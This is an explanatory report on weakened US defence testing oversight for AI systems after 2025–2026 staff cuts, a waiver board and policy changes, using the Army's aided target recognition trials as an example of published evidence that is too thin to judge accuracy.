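The manual comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses new weapons for the Pentagon and Congress. The office has since lost most of its staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the congressional audit agency GAO, describes a May 2025 order to remove functions that the law did not require and reduce the civilian workforce. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Staffing had risen to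 45 by September 2025.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for buying new systems. GAO (2026) reports that staff feared the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The end of a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO warned of a greater risk that systems reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm a case of this.

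An AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Legal duties to carry out operational and live-fire tests therefore remain for the programmes they cover. Many of the detailed rules on data, including the withheld test set, come from department policy, and the board could apparently waive those.

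The memorandum neither mentions nor cancels the 2024 manual, but it orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. The manual is therefore an unreliable guide to what a given programme must now do. To find out, a buyer would need to see the programme's approved test plan and any waivers.

Congress has also added requirements. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the defence act for fiscal 2026 creates a steering committee of senior officials whose work includes forming policy on evaluating AI. The act also provides for a framework for assessing AI, though the legal publication Lawfare cautions that the department may apply it with less emphasis on safety than the text suggests. The board can't waive these duties, but the duty to create a framework doesn't set a minimum number of test vehicles.

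Outsiders also have less evidence to examine. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the test office removed its annual reports from public view, including ones that had been available for years. Readers now need a department access card, although the law requires the reports to be published online. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them. A list of the conditions in which a recogniser fails would indeed help an enemy, but the department could withhold such details and still publish the number of vehicles, sites and passes behind an accuracy figure.

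### Faster fielding, or more testing first?

Hegseth argues for accepting more risk when buying weapons to reduce risk in combat. Delay also puts troops at risk, because they have to fight with an older system while they wait years for a better one. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he treats obstacles to AI, including test and evaluation, as "operational risks". The Department of War strategy relies instead on continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days and frequent updates. An advantage of field use is that it could expose a recogniser to sites and weather that no small trial would include.

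However, field experience replaces a trial only if someone records what each object really was. Soldiers may notice a false alarm when they look at the image, but they won't usually learn about a vehicle that both they and the software missed. The strategy's main planned measures for AI systems are how much people use them and how they affect missions, but people can use a recogniser heavily without knowing its error rate.

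Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, take a position between the two camps. They think the removal of many barriers is overdue, but argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They also criticise the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for both rapid deployment and assurance but, by their account, neither makes an office responsible for assurance nor funds it. They note that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Their main concern is generative AI, whose models change more often than most recognisers do. But they also argue that operators who don't know when a system fails may stop trusting it and work around it, which applies to recognisers as well.

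Some of the conflict between speed and testing is avoidable. GAO has separately recommended that testers take part in acquisition planning and that the department test in repeated cycles, which could reveal problems earlier. Collecting and labelling images of real vehicles is the slow part of testing a recogniser. Once a withheld set of images exists, testers can run a new version on it in hours, so waiving that check would save little time. Speed is a better reason to skip repeating an entire field trial after a minor update, provided that the conditions of use have stayed the same.

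### The Army's aided target recognition tests

A current example is the US Army's aided target recognition software, AiTR, which finds possible targets in sensor images for soldiers to check. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes earlier research that focused on ground vehicles and the current aim of putting the software on small drones. The C5ISR Center is an Army laboratory for sensors and communications.

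In autumn 2026 the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that the centre had tested AiTR with an operational unit and used soldiers' comments to adapt it to drone missions. The engineers were combining AiTR with software that lets several drones work together. After that, the centre planned a live flight test with the Army's Aviation and Missile Center at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

The article describes training images from a range of environments, meant to help the models find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any targets. It also omits how many vehicles, passes and sites the trial included, and whether the test vehicles or locations had appeared in the training images. The Army may well have recorded all of this, and some of it may be sensitive, but readers can't calculate even the simplest confidence bound from the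 published account.

Working with a real unit is still useful. Soldiers can show that a display is confusing, that alarms come too often to check, or that the software doesn't suit the way they fly the drone. The 2024 manual also calls for this kind of evidence, under human-machine integration. But a unit's approval of the software doesn't show how often it is wrong, which has to be measured by counting hits and misses against known vehicles.

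Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported in late November 2026 that the Army had delivered nearly 1,500 launched effects, small drones that troops release from aircraft or vehicles, across 11 divisions and three task forces. The Army is assessing AiTR software for use on this class of drone, but the figure does not show how many drones have it. Yuma is a desert range, so even a large and well-designed test there would provide little evidence about AiTR's performance on vehicles under trees or in snow.
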